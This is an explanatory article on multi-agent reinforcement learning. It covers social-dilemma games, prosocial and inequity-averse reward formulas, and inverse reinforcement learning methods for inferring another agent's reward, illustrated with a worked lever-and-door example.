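# Inferring other agents' rewards from their behaviour to make reinforcement learners less selfish

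## Why would an agent need to work out what another agent wants?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns it the most reward. The reward is a number that the designers attach to events in the agent's environment, such as a point for each apple it collects. Much of the theory deals with a single agent. When several agents share an environment, each one's actions can help or harm the others, and an agent that learns only from its own reward has no reason to take those effects into account. Researchers call such an agent selfish, without implying malice.

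In a simulation, a simple way to make a learner less selfish is to add the other agents' rewards to its own. Outside simulations, the learner usually has no access to those rewards, but it can often watch what the other agents do. Researchers in a small field are studying whether a learner can estimate from this behaviour what is good or bad for the other agents, and become less selfish by training on the estimate. Most of the experiments use small simulated games, where researchers know the true rewards and can check the result.

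### A door that costs 1 to open

Two agents are in a room with a shut door. One of them, the learner, can open the door by pulling a lever, but it receives a reward of −1 for doing so. The other receives a reward of 10 if it walks through the door, but it cannot reach the lever. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a game much like this one, in which the agent at the lever can never receive a positive reward and the best total for the pair is 9.

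This room can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, here whether the door is open and where each agent stands. The learner's *actions* are to pull the lever or to wait. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *task reward* is the reward the environment gives the learner for its own task, here −1 for pulling and 0 for waiting. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t.

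The *Q-function*, Q(s, a), gives the sum of discounted future rewards that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent with an accurate Q-function for the best policy only has to pick the action with the highest value. If the learner counts only its task reward, Q(shut, pull) is −1 and Q(shut, wait) is 0, so it waits. More training will not change this, because waiting is the correct solution to the problem its designers set. Waiting spares the learner a reward of −1, but the pair's total reward is 9 lower than if the learner had pulled.

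Now suppose that the learner trains on a *combined reward* instead:

combined reward = (1 − w) × task reward + w × the other agent's reward

The *social weight* w runs from 0, which is purely selfish, to 1. If the other agent walks through at once, pulling the lever is worth (1 − w) × (−1) + w × 10 = 11w − 1. Waiting is still worth 0, so the learner opens the door when w exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09. In general, if the learner loses c and the other agent gains g, the threshold is c / (c + g), which is small when g is much larger than c.

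The threshold of 1/11 depends on the other agent arriving promptly. If it needs ten steps to reach the door and γ is 0.9, its reward of 10 is discounted to about 3.5, and the threshold rises to about 0.22. If it walks through only one time in ten, the expected gain is 1 and the learner needs a weight above 1/2. What the learner should do therefore depends on the other agent's policy, which may change as that agent learns.

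The standard model for such situations is the *Markov game*. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a separate reward function for each agent, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and all agents' actions. Often each agent observes only part of the state. Usually, every agent runs its own learning algorithm, treats the others as part of the environment, and maximises its own expected discounted sum of rewards.

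### Three games for testing selfishness

The door is a one-sided case, because the learner gains nothing by opening it. In most of the games researchers use, selfish agents also hurt themselves. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) named these games sequential social dilemmas. Older work had relied on games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating is a single move. Leibo and colleagues argued that in real dilemmas, cooperation is a property of a whole policy. Sharing a fishery, for example, depends on how people fish over time.

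A *sequential social dilemma* is a Markov game in which the policies that are best for each agent individually leave all of them worse off than cooperation would. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) makes this precise for any number of players by dividing policies into cooperating and defecting ones and comparing average payoffs as the number of cooperators varies. The average payoff must be higher when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and higher than the payoff from cooperating while the others exploit you. Agents must also have at least one of two temptations to defect. *Fear* means that defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating when few others cooperate, and *greed* means that it does so when many others cooperate.

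**Escape Room**, which Yang and colleagues introduced, extends the door problem to a group. Each of N agents chooses among the start position, the lever and the door. The door opens only if at least M agents are at the lever in the same step, and an agent at the open door earns 10. In the original rules, an agent loses 1 for moving while too few agents are at the lever, and an episode (one round of play, after which the game resets) ends when an agent gets out or after five steps. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses a simpler version in which an agent loses 1 for pulling the lever, every agent at the open door earns 10, and M is half the group, rounded up. With five agents, three must pull the lever, so the best total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Selfish learners score far less. In Yang and colleagues' runs, they either stayed where they were or rushed to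 a closed door.

Escape Room fits the formal definition only on a loose reading. If all five agents pull the lever, nobody is at the door and each earns −1, which is worse than doing nothing. Cooperation benefits everyone only if it means taking turns at the lever over many episodes.

**Clean Up** is a public-goods game from Hughes and colleagues. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect in an orchard, while waste builds up in a river some distance away. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and stop growing above a certain level. Each episode starts above that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and the agent has to leave the orchard to do it. In the original game, agents can also fire a beam that subtracts 50 from another agent's reward and 1 from their own.

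How badly selfish learners do here depends on the implementation. In *SocialJax*, a suite of such games built for fast training, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured a return of 0 for agents on individual rewards and 1,780 for agents that counted each co-player's reward half as much as their own. On a different map, the selfish agents of Mohamed and colleagues did some cleaning and averaged 248 in total, compared with 1,530 for agents that added the others' true rewards to their own.

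In **Commons Harvest**, agents need to show restraint instead of doing the work that Clean Up requires. Apples are again worth 1, but they regrow only near other apples. In Hughes and colleagues' version, an empty spot grows a new apple with probability 0.05 per step if three or more apples are close by, 0.02 if there are two, and 0.005 if there is one. If there are none, it stays empty permanently. The average wait for a new apple is therefore 20 steps with three apples nearby and 200 with one, and eating the last apple ends the supply. An agent that spares the last apple has no guarantee that the next agent will. This game also has the fining beam. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Mohamed and colleagues' selfish learners ate their apples at step 46 on average.

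Agents have different reasons to act selfishly in Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Guo and colleagues showed this by mixing agents trained on a shared reward with agents trained on individual rewards and plotting what each kind earned. In Commons Harvest the reason is fear, because when others defect, an agent does better by grabbing apples too. In Clean Up the reason is greed, because apples grow only if at least three agents clean, but once enough are cleaning, any other agent gains by staying in the orchard.

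### Adding the other agents' rewards

A *social preference* is a term in an agent's objective that depends on how other agents fare. Three formulas recur in the literature, and they can lead agents to behave quite differently.

The *prosocial reward* is the simplest. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, defined it for two agents as

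Uᵢ = (1 − α) rᵢ + α rⱼ

where rᵢ is the agent's own reward and rⱼ its partner's. This is the combined reward with α as the social weight. They call an agent selfish at 0, fully prosocial at 0.5 and selfless at 1, and they advise against going above 0.5. Up to that point an agent gives up some of its own payoff only if the total rises. Beyond it, waste becomes attractive: at a weight of 0.9 the learner would pay 1 to hand over 0.2.

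A learner can also have a self-interested reason to care about its partner. In a Stag Hunt, two players do best by hunting together, but hunting alone is the worst outcome, so cautious learners often settle for the safe alternative. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved for the two-player, two-action case that making just one player more prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. The prosocial player then gets more reward too. This reason does not apply to the door, because opening it never brings the learner any reward.

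Papers write the weight in several ways. Some fix the weight on the agent's own reward at 1 and multiply the other's reward by an *altruism level* λ, so that the agent maximises rᵢ + λrⱼ. Dividing by 1 + λ gives the combined reward with w = λ / (1 + λ). Others use a *degree of selfishness* β, which is the weight on the agent's own reward, 1 − w. Guo and colleagues call the same quantity "self-interest", s. The rows below for a quarter, a half and three quarters are settings they used in a two-player game.

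| Setting, with two agents | w | λ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely selfish | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Threshold for opening the door | 1/11 | 1/10 | 10/11 |
| Other's reward counts a quarter as much as one's own | 1/5 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| Half as much | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Three quarters as much | 3/7 | 3/4 | 4/7 |
| Equally | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Selfless | 1 | no finite value | 0 |

With more than two agents, the conversion from λ to w depends on what λ multiplies. If λ multiplies the average reward of the others, the conversion is the same as for two agents. If it multiplies the reward of each of the N − 1 others separately, w = λ(N − 1) / (1 + λ(N − 1)). When all agents count equally (λ = 1), this gives a w of 4/5 for five agents, compared with 1/2 for two.

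The conversions hold for the best policy, which does not change when every reward is scaled up by the same factor. But rescaling can affect how well a learning algorithm does. In a control experiment in Commons Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues only rescaled each agent's own reward, using no information about other agents, and the group's return still rose from 211 to 302. So experiments that use the same w but different reward scales are not quite equivalent.

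*Social value orientation* comes from social psychology and sets a target for how rewards should divide. In McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, the division is an angle, θ = arctan(m / rᵢ), where m is the average reward of the other agents. An agent that takes everything is at 0°, and an equal split is at 45°. The agent has a target angle θ₀ and pays for missing it:

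Uᵢ = rᵢ − k · |θ₀ − θ|

An agent with 6 apples in a group where the others average 2 has an angle of about 18°, which is 27° below a target of 45°. The factor k sets the size of the penalty. McKee and colleagues call this factor w, but it is not a social weight in the sense above.

The angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, so a group where everyone earns 1 scores the same as one where everyone earns 100. That may be why a target of 45° does so little in Clean Up. In experiments by McKee and colleagues, populations in which every agent had this target ended with a total return of 1.1, compared with 564 when the target was 90°. Guo and colleagues later found the same pattern (51 against 1,411). Mohamed and colleagues use the name for a different formula, which is much closer to the prosocial reward. It is a weighted sum of the agent's own outcome and the others' average, and the angle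 sets the ratio of the weights.

*Inequity aversion* penalises gaps. Hughes and colleagues took it from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Both sums run over the other agents. The first penalises being behind, which the paper likens to envy, and the second penalises being ahead, which it likens to guilt. (This β is unrelated to the degree of selfishness.) In a game with many steps, one agent may eat now and another twenty steps later, so comparing their rewards at a single step means little. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

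In the door example, inequity aversion can make matters worse. If both agents start from zero, opening the door leaves the learner at −1 and the other at 10, a gap of 11, so the learner's utility is −1 − 11α. It then has even less reason to pull the lever than a selfish agent. If the learner is already 12 ahead, opening the door cuts its lead to 1. It loses 1 but avoids a penalty of 11β, so it opens the door if β exceeds 1/11. A smaller β can be enough when the penalty for being ahead recurs at every step. Inequity aversion therefore makes an agent generous only when it is ahead. Hughes and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour in a small game where one agent starts with all the apples and can press a button to send the uneaten ones to the other. Learners averse to being ahead pressed the button, while selfish learners did not.

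### When the other rewards are hidden

All of these formulas contain rⱼ. The agents of Hughes and colleagues received every player's running reward total at every step, and Yang and colleagues had to give such agents the same totals as an extra input when they reran them as a baseline. Mohamed and colleagues object that such a signal "exists in simulation but rarely outside it". People cannot see how rewarding an experience is for someone else, and carmakers have no reason to tell one another their autonomous vehicles' objectives. Hughes and colleagues had already noted that privacy may make the group's rewards unavailable.

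Giving other agents incentives to cooperate does not entirely remove the difficulty. Yang and colleagues built agents that learn to reward one another, and these agents solved Escape Room. But an agent that cannot access the others' internals has to observe or estimate their rewards to predict how they will respond to an incentive.

What remains is to put an estimate where the true reward stood:

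combined reward = (1 − w) × task reward + w × inferred reward

The *inferred reward* is an estimate, made from observations, of how good an event is for another agent or by a group's standards. The *observed agent* is the agent that the learner watches and whose reward it cannot see. Errors in the estimate directly affect the learner's behaviour. If the learner estimates the value of the open door at 4 instead of 10, it must give the inferred reward a weight above 1/5 before it pulls the lever. If it gets the sign wrong and infers that the other agent dislikes open doors, no weight will make it pull the lever, and a larger weight will only strengthen its preference for keeping the door shut.

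A learner could estimate another agent's reward from three sources, one of which is its own reward. If it has collected 10 at an open door, it can assume that any other agent it sees there gets 10 too, as the agents of Mohamed and colleagues do. This works only if both agents get the same reward from the same event.

The learner can also pick up the standards of a group, either by watching a community in which whoever stands near a lever uses it to open the door for others, or from people's judgments of how such situations turned out. It can then learn to score opening the door as good conduct without working out how much the agent on the other side values that, so it may open doors that nobody wants to walk through.

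An agent can also infer what another agent wants from what it does. If the other agent crosses the room every time the door opens, and gives up other rewards to get there, it presumably gets something out of it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* quantifies this by estimating a reward function from behaviour. It does not require the two agents to have the same tastes, but it depends heavily on an assumption about how the observed agent chooses.

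## How is one agent's reward worked out from its behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function that would explain an agent's recorded behaviour. The recordings, called *demonstrations*, consist of the states the agent was in and the actions it took there. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for optimal behaviour, meaning that no other policy would have earned the agent more reward.

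Most IRL research has aimed to train robots from an expert's demonstrations, not to make learners less selfish. Designers often find it hard to write down a reward for a task, so they infer one from the demonstrations and train a robot on it. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that writing down a reward is hard even for putting a peg into a hole using camera images. A reward estimate that is good enough for copying an agent can still be too poor for helping it.

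### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Most IRL methods rely on the *Bellman equation*. For an agent that follows the best policy, it is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, ·)

The value of an action, called its Q-value, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If chance affects the next state, the second term is an average over the possible next states. A reward function explains an agent's behaviour if, in every state, the action the agent takes has the highest Q-value. When rewards depend only on the state, this test only requires comparing the values of the states that the actions lead to, as Oh derives in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

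Many reward functions pass this test. Suppose the observed agent in the room with the door walks through whenever the door is open. A reward of 10 for walking through explains this, and so does a reward of 0.1. A reward of 0 for everything also passes, because then all policies are equally good.

This hardly matters for copying. Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm's policy performs nearly as well as the expert's, measured by the expert's own reward, even though the algorithm may never find that reward. But the learner at the lever has to decide whether letting the other agent through the door is worth a penalty of 1, which depends on whether the other agent's reward is 10 or 0.1.

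### Mistakes reveal how much is at stake

An agent that never makes a mistake reveals which action it prefers, but not by how much. Most IRL methods therefore assume that the agent chooses noisily, and that it makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

P(a | s) = exp(η Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(η Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b. The *rationality parameter* η sets how sensitive the agent is to differences in value. At η = 0 the agent picks at random, and when η is large it picks the best action almost every time. Researchers call this rule softmax choice, Boltzmann rationality or noisy rationality.

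*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) describes two sets of assumptions that lead to the softmax rule. Economists assume that the agent is fully rational but that a random shock, unseen by the observer, changes the reward of each action at each step. If the shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the agent's choices follow the softmax rule exactly. Machine learning researchers usually assume that the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random its policy is.

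Suppose an agent chooses A over B 88% of the time. The odds are 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3 to 1. Under the softmax rule, the natural logarithm of the odds equals η times the difference in value:

η × (Q(A) − Q(B)) = ln 7.3 ≈ 2

If η is 1, A is worth 2 more than B. If η is 10, the difference is 0.2. An agent with strong preferences that chooses carelessly can therefore behave exactly like one with weak preferences that chooses carefully. More observations would give a more precise estimate of the 88%, but they would not separate η from the difference in reward. Many papers set η to 1.

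This matters because the learner adds the estimate to its own reward. It would not matter if the learner only wanted to rank outcomes for the other agent. Suppose the learner assumes an η that is ten times too high, so all its inferred rewards are ten times too small. With a social weight of 1/2, it will behave as if it knew the true reward and had a weight of 1/11. That is exactly the threshold for opening the door, so a learner meant to count both agents equally would be indifferent about pulling the lever.

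Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, handle this by rescaling the inferred reward. They assume that both agents' rewards are weighted sums of the same known features, which are events that either happen or do not. They infer the observed agent's weights, then multiply them all by one factor so that the sum of their absolute values equals the learner's. For example, if the absolute values sum to 4 for the learner and 20 for the observed agent, they divide each inferred weight by 5. This makes the two rewards comparable by assuming that both agents care equally strongly overall. If the observed agent were nearly indifferent to everything, rescaling would therefore make its preferences appear as strong overall as the learner's.

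### Maximum-entropy, Bayesian and adversarial IRL

Three families of methods build on noisy choice. They differ in how they search for a reward and in what they return.

**Maximum-entropy IRL** assumes that the agent maximises reward plus entropy, and looks for the reward that makes the observed actions most likely. Most current methods use a version called maximum causal entropy IRL, according to *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). With η set to 1, the value of a state is a smoothed maximum over the values of its actions, V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)). The algorithm starts with a guess at the reward, such as a weight for each feature, and works out the noisy policy an agent with that reward would follow. It then compares how often each feature occurs under that policy and in the demonstrations. If the observed agent goes through doors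 more often than the simulated one, the algorithm raises the weight on going through doors. It repeats this until the frequencies match, then returns a single reward function and its policy. This takes a lot of computation, because every change to the reward means solving a reinforcement learning problem again.

**Bayesian IRL** returns a probability for each candidate reward, not just a single best one. It multiplies the *prior*, which is the candidate's probability before any observations, by the probability of the observed actions under that candidate. Suppose η = 1 and an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to value A at 2 more than B or to value both the same. If the agent picks A three times, the probability of those choices is 0.88³ ≈ 0.68 under the first hypothesis and 0.5³ ≈ 0.13 under the second, so the probability that it prefers A rises from 50% to about 85%. If it picks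 B next, that probability drops to 57%. A learner could use these probabilities to be cautious when it is unsure what the other agent wants. But computing them for every possible reward takes a lot of computation, so many methods use only the most probable candidate. Wei and colleagues do this too, although they note that approximating the full distribution is feasible.

**Adversarial IRL** trains a reward function and a policy in turns, which avoids solving the whole problem at each step. Each round adjusts the reward function to score the demonstrations above the policy's behaviour, then adjusts the policy to raise its own score. Training ends when the policy's behaviour scores as well as the demonstrations. The method works well on large problems, but the alternating training can be hard to stabilise. As van der Laan and colleagues describe them, generative adversarial imitation learning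 (GAIL) aims to match how often the expert visits each state and takes each action, while adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) also recovers a reward, up to an ambiguity called shaping. A method that yields only a policy to copy is of little use to a learner that needs to add an inferred reward to its own.

### From a classifier to a reward

Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, found a way to avoid both the repeated solving and the adversarial training. Senadeera and colleagues use their method to infer the observed agent's reward while their learner trains. It works as follows:

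1. Train a classifier on the demonstrations to predict the observed agent's action from the state. The classifier gives each action a score, q(s, a), and predicts the one with the highest score.
2. Treat the scores as a Q-function. An optimal agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, and the classifier picks the action with the highest score, so the two play the same role.
3. Rearrange the Bellman equation to get a reward for each recorded step: r(s, a) = q(s, a) − γ max q(s′, ·).
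4. Fit a function to these rewards by regression. This averages out chance differences in where an action led, and gives estimates for situations that are not in the recordings.

Suppose, for example, that the door is open and the observed agent is one step away from it. The agent can step towards the door or wait, and once at the door it can go through or wait. Going through earns 10 and ends the episode, every other action earns 0, and γ is 0.9. The true Q-values are then 10 for going through, 9 for waiting at the door, 9 for stepping towards it and 8.1 for waiting one step away. An agent with η = 1 that chooses noisily according to these values goes through 73% of the time when at the door, and steps towards it 71% of the time when one step away.

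A classifier trained on this agent might produce either these Q-values as scores, or scores of 1 and 0 at the door and 0.9 and 0 one step away. The differences between actions within each state are the same in both cases, so the predicted probabilities are also the same. The table shows the rewards that step 3 recovers in each case.

| Situation | Action | Score | Recovered reward | Alternative score | Recovered reward |
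|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the door | Go through | 10 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| At the door | Wait | 9 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 | 0 | 0 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.9 |
| One step away | Step towards it | 9 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 |
| One step away | Wait | 8.1 | 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 | 0 | 0 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.81 |

The method recovers the true rewards when its scores are the true Q-values. With the alternative scores, the observed agent seems to get a reward of only 1 for going through and to dislike waiting. Both reward functions make the same policy optimal.

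The recordings may not contain every action. If the agent always goes through an open door, nobody has seen it wait there, and a regression could assign waiting any reward. Klein and colleagues' theory assumes that other recordings, not necessarily of the expert, cover the missing actions. Without such recordings, Klein's thesis, *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, uses a rule of thumb that gives every action the agent did not take a reward 1 lower than the lowest reward recovered for an action it did take.

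The thesis tested this version on two standard problems. In the first, a car has to reach the top of a hill, and agents trained on the recovered reward did almost as well as the expert. The second is a highway simulator, where the expert was rewarded for speed and penalised for collisions and leaving the road. There, the method did slightly better than two other IRL methods when it had 49 or more recorded steps.

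Klein and colleagues also proved that the expert's policy is close to optimal for the recovered reward if the classifier and the regression make only small errors. This guarantees that the recovered reward explains the behaviour, but not that it is close to the true reward, and the recovered reward in the table is not close to it.

### A shift that the observed agent's behaviour does not reveal

The alternative scores in the table are an instance of a general ambiguity. Add any number f(s) to the scores of all actions in state s. In the softmax rule, this multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. A classifier that picks the highest score is unaffected too. But the recovered reward becomes

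q(s, a) + f(s) − γ max [q(s′, ·) + f(s′)] = r(s, a) + f(s) − γ f(s′)

The added term, f(s) − γf(s′), is called *potential-based shaping* (usually written γφ(s′) − φ(s), with φ = −f). When the discounted terms are summed over a sequence of steps, the −γf(s′) from each step cancels the f(s) from the next, leaving only f of the starting state. The agent cannot change where it started, so the best policy stays the same. In the table, f is −9 at the door and −8.1 one step away.

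Van der Laan and colleagues proved that, under softmax choice with η fixed, this is the only ambiguity that remains when inferring a reward from behaviour in a given environment. The logarithm of the probability that the agent takes each action is always a reward that fits. All other rewards that fit equally well are shaped versions of it.

An agent that takes the observed agent's place can ignore the shift, but it can change whether the learner pulls the lever. Suppose the door is shut, the observed agent is standing in front of it, and pulling the lever lets that agent through one step later. With the true reward of 10, this is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the observed agent, and the learner pulls if its social weight is above 1/10. With the alternative reward of 1, it is worth 0.9, and the learner needs a weight above 0.53. Both thresholds assume that the learner takes waiting at a shut door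 to be worth 0.

This is consistent with the result that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, because that result holds only if the shaping term is also added on the step when the door opens. There the term would be 0 − 0.9 × (−9) = 8.1, which is the difference between 9 and 0.9. If the door always stayed shut in the recordings, they contain no such step, and nothing the agent does in front of a shut door reveals how large the term should be. Van der Laan and colleagues make the general point that a shaped reward is good enough for comparing policies in the environment where the agent was observed, but not when the same actions start leading to different states. A learner that starts opening doors changes where the other agent's actions lead.

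To choose one of the possible rewards, an observer has to add an assumption. A common one is that a particular action, such as waiting, has a reward of 0 in every state. At the door, waiting is then worth 0.9 times as much as going through. Since the scores differ by 1, going through must be worth 10, which is correct. Another common assumption is that the rewards in each state sum to 0, in which case the same behaviour implies that going through is worth only 0.91. The data can't show which assumption is right, and a learner designed to help the agent would underestimate this reward by a factor of eleven if it used the second one.

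Van der Laan and colleagues turned this analysis into a method that resembles Klein and colleagues' but includes such an assumption from the start. It also begins with a classifier, then runs a series of regressions to find the one shift that makes the rewards satisfy the assumption. They compared it with maximum-entropy IRL in small grid worlds. When the true reward was too complex for the baseline's linear model, the new method's policy was much closer to the true one. The paper's text and its table give different figures, but the gap is more than tenfold in both. The method can multiply errors in the classifier by up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for a γ of 0.9 and 33 for the 0.97 used in the experiments.

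### When the agent does not choose as assumed

The discussion so far assumes that the observer is right about how the agent chooses. If the observer is wrong, the errors in the inferred reward can be much larger, and more data will not correct them.

Suppose that going through the door is worth 2 to the observed agent, and that the agent considers only the immediate reward of each action. At the door, it goes through 88% of the time. One step away, it steps forward only half the time, because neither action brings an immediate reward. The observer correctly assumes that η is 1 and that waiting is worth 0, but it wrongly assumes that the agent plans ahead with a γ of 0.9. From the difference of 2 at the door, it infers that going through is worth 20. Its model can then explain the agent's hesitation one step away only if stepping forward has a reward of −18. The observer concludes that an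 agent one step away gains nothing from having the door open (−18 + 0.9 × 20 = 0), so a learner using this estimate would never pull the lever for it.

Wrong beliefs can have a similar effect. An agent may head for a door because it values what is behind the door, or because it wrongly expects the door to lead somewhere else. Wei and colleagues therefore estimate the agent's reward together with its beliefs about how the environment works. They point out that an observer cannot tell a high reward from overly optimistic beliefs without assuming something about how accurate the beliefs are. Their method has a setting for this assumption, and in simulated robot tasks the method worked best when they assumed the agent's beliefs were accurate.

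Agents that are still learning also break the usual assumption that the observed agent behaves optimally, and in a shared environment the other agents may well be learning. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues instead assume that the observed agent's policy improves over time. The observer infers the reward from the direction in which the behaviour changes. This could even let the observer outperform the agent it watched.

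With people, the mistakes are often systematic. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) reviews work on this problem. Noisy rationality has described human behaviour better than perfect rationality in several data sets, but it treats mistakes as random. If someone keeps making the same mistake, a method that assumes random mistakes will infer that they want the result. Some researchers have therefore modelled specific biases, such as a tendency to overvalue the near future, and estimated them together with the preferences, but this works only for biases they thought to include.

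Newer methods still have this problem. The method of van der Laan and colleagues relies on the softmax rule, and they leave other distributions of shocks to future work. They call one of their tests "misspecified", but in it they changed the form of the reward, not the softmax rule.

### Can an observer learn how the agent chooses?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot infer both an agent's reward and its way of choosing from its behaviour without further assumptions. They describe an agent as a pair of a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. They assume that the observer knows the agent's policy and the environment perfectly, and only has to work out which pair produced the policy.

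Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because some planner will turn it into the observed policy. For the agent that always walks through the open door, the possibilities include:

- It likes being outside and plans well.
- It dislikes being outside and always picks the worst action by its own standards.
- It does not care about anything and walks through doors out of habit.
- It has no interest in being outside, but each action it takes is rewarding in itself.

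A learner should open the door if it accepts the first explanation and keep it shut if it accepts the second. If it accepts the third, the door does not matter. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward function compatible with the behaviour under which the helper's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data, does not help identify an agent's reward. They measure the simplicity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program for the policy needs only a few more lines to describe the agent that acts out of habit, so that explanation is among the simplest. Adding two minus signs to any pair gives another, with the reward −R and a planner that reverses it. The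 two pairs predict the same behaviour and are almost equally simple. The softmax rule has the same ambiguity. With η = −1, choosing A 88% of the time means that A is worth 2 *less* than B. Researchers rule this out by assuming that η is positive.

The weaker part of the argument that simplicity leads an observer astray is its claim that the explanation people would find reasonable is clearly more complicated than the one based on habit. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture. They point out that a reasonable account would have to specify how strong each human bias is in each situation, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for telling preferences from biases. But human behaviour is complicated, and its shortest description might well be in terms of what people want and how they try to get it. In that case, the explanation based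 on habit would be slightly longer than the reasonable one, because it would have to include a description of the behaviour.

This objection does not remove the opposite pair, which remains nearly as simple however complicated people are. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post by one of the paper's authors, responds to the argument that the same trick works on any scientific theory and physicists do not worry about it. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one people use. But a learner meant to help has to know the reward itself, because opposite rewards call for opposite actions.

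Another reply is that observers have more evidence than actions alone, because people also say what they want and admit to mistakes, for example by saying that they would be exercising if they were more sensible. Such statements rule out the strange explanations only if the observer assumes that they are usually sincere and accurate. This is plausible, but it is another assumption about how behaviour relates to preferences.

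Armstrong and Mindermann still see some hope of inferring preferences. People regularly judge one another's wishes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and suggest that a small number might be enough, with data supplying the rest. One approach they consider promising is to start with a flexible, noisily rational planner and let it adapt to the systematic mistakes in the data.

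How much this matters depends on who is being observed. In a simulated game, researchers usually trained the observed agent themselves, so they know that its algorithm maximises reward, what its discount factor is, and how much randomness it adds to its choices. They can therefore give the learner the right model of how the agent chooses, which nobody can do for a person.

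## Can selfish and altruistic motives be told apart when the observed agents react to one another?

Suppose the learner now watches two other agents in the room with the door. One, the puller, loses 1 each time it pulls the lever, and the other, the walker, earns 10 by going through the door. The puller pulls most of the time, and the learner has to work out whether it likes pulling levers or dislikes it and does it for the walker's sake.

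A learner meant to help both agents should act differently in these two cases, taking over the lever if the puller dislikes the job and leaving it alone if the puller enjoys it. The learner also has to avoid counting the walker's reward twice. An altruistic puller behaves as if it earned something when the walker gets through, so a learner that adds up what each agent seems to want counts the walker's 10 once for the walker and again, in part, for the puller. A spiteful puller makes the learner undercount that reward. If the puller gives it a weight of −1, the two contributions cancel out, and the learner assigns no value to an open door.

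The learner therefore needs each agent's *intrinsic reward*, which is how much the agent values an event apart from any concern for others. Behaviour reveals at best the *effective reward*, which also includes that concern.

### When the best action depends on the others

Single-agent IRL treats everyone except the observed agent as part of the environment. This works only while the others keep to fixed policies, because the same reward leads to different behaviour when they learn or are replaced. In an Escape Room that needs two agents at the lever, an agent that values the door at 10 may stay at the start because nobody ever joins it. An observer that ignores the others will conclude that the agent does not care about the door.

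With several agents, the meaning of optimal behaviour is also unclear, because each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies. Game theorists instead use equilibria, such as the *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a Nash equilibrium assumes agents never choose a worse action, so it fits noisy demonstrations badly.

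The *quantal response equilibrium* (QRE), which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, allows for mistakes. It applies the softmax rule to every agent at once:

πᵢ(a | s) = exp(η Q̄ᵢ(s, a)) / Σ exp(η Q̄ᵢ(s, b))

Here Q̄ᵢ(s, a) is the value of action a to agent i, averaged over the other agents' actions under their own policies. The policies form a QRE if this equation holds for every agent in every state.

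Suppose that η is 1, the puller gives the walker's reward a weight of 0.2, and discounting is negligible. At an open door, the walker goes through almost every time, because a reward of 10 is much more than 0. Pulling is then worth −1 + 0.2 × 10 = 1 to the puller, so it pulls 73% of the time. If the walker went through only half the time, pulling would be worth 0, so the puller would pull half the time.

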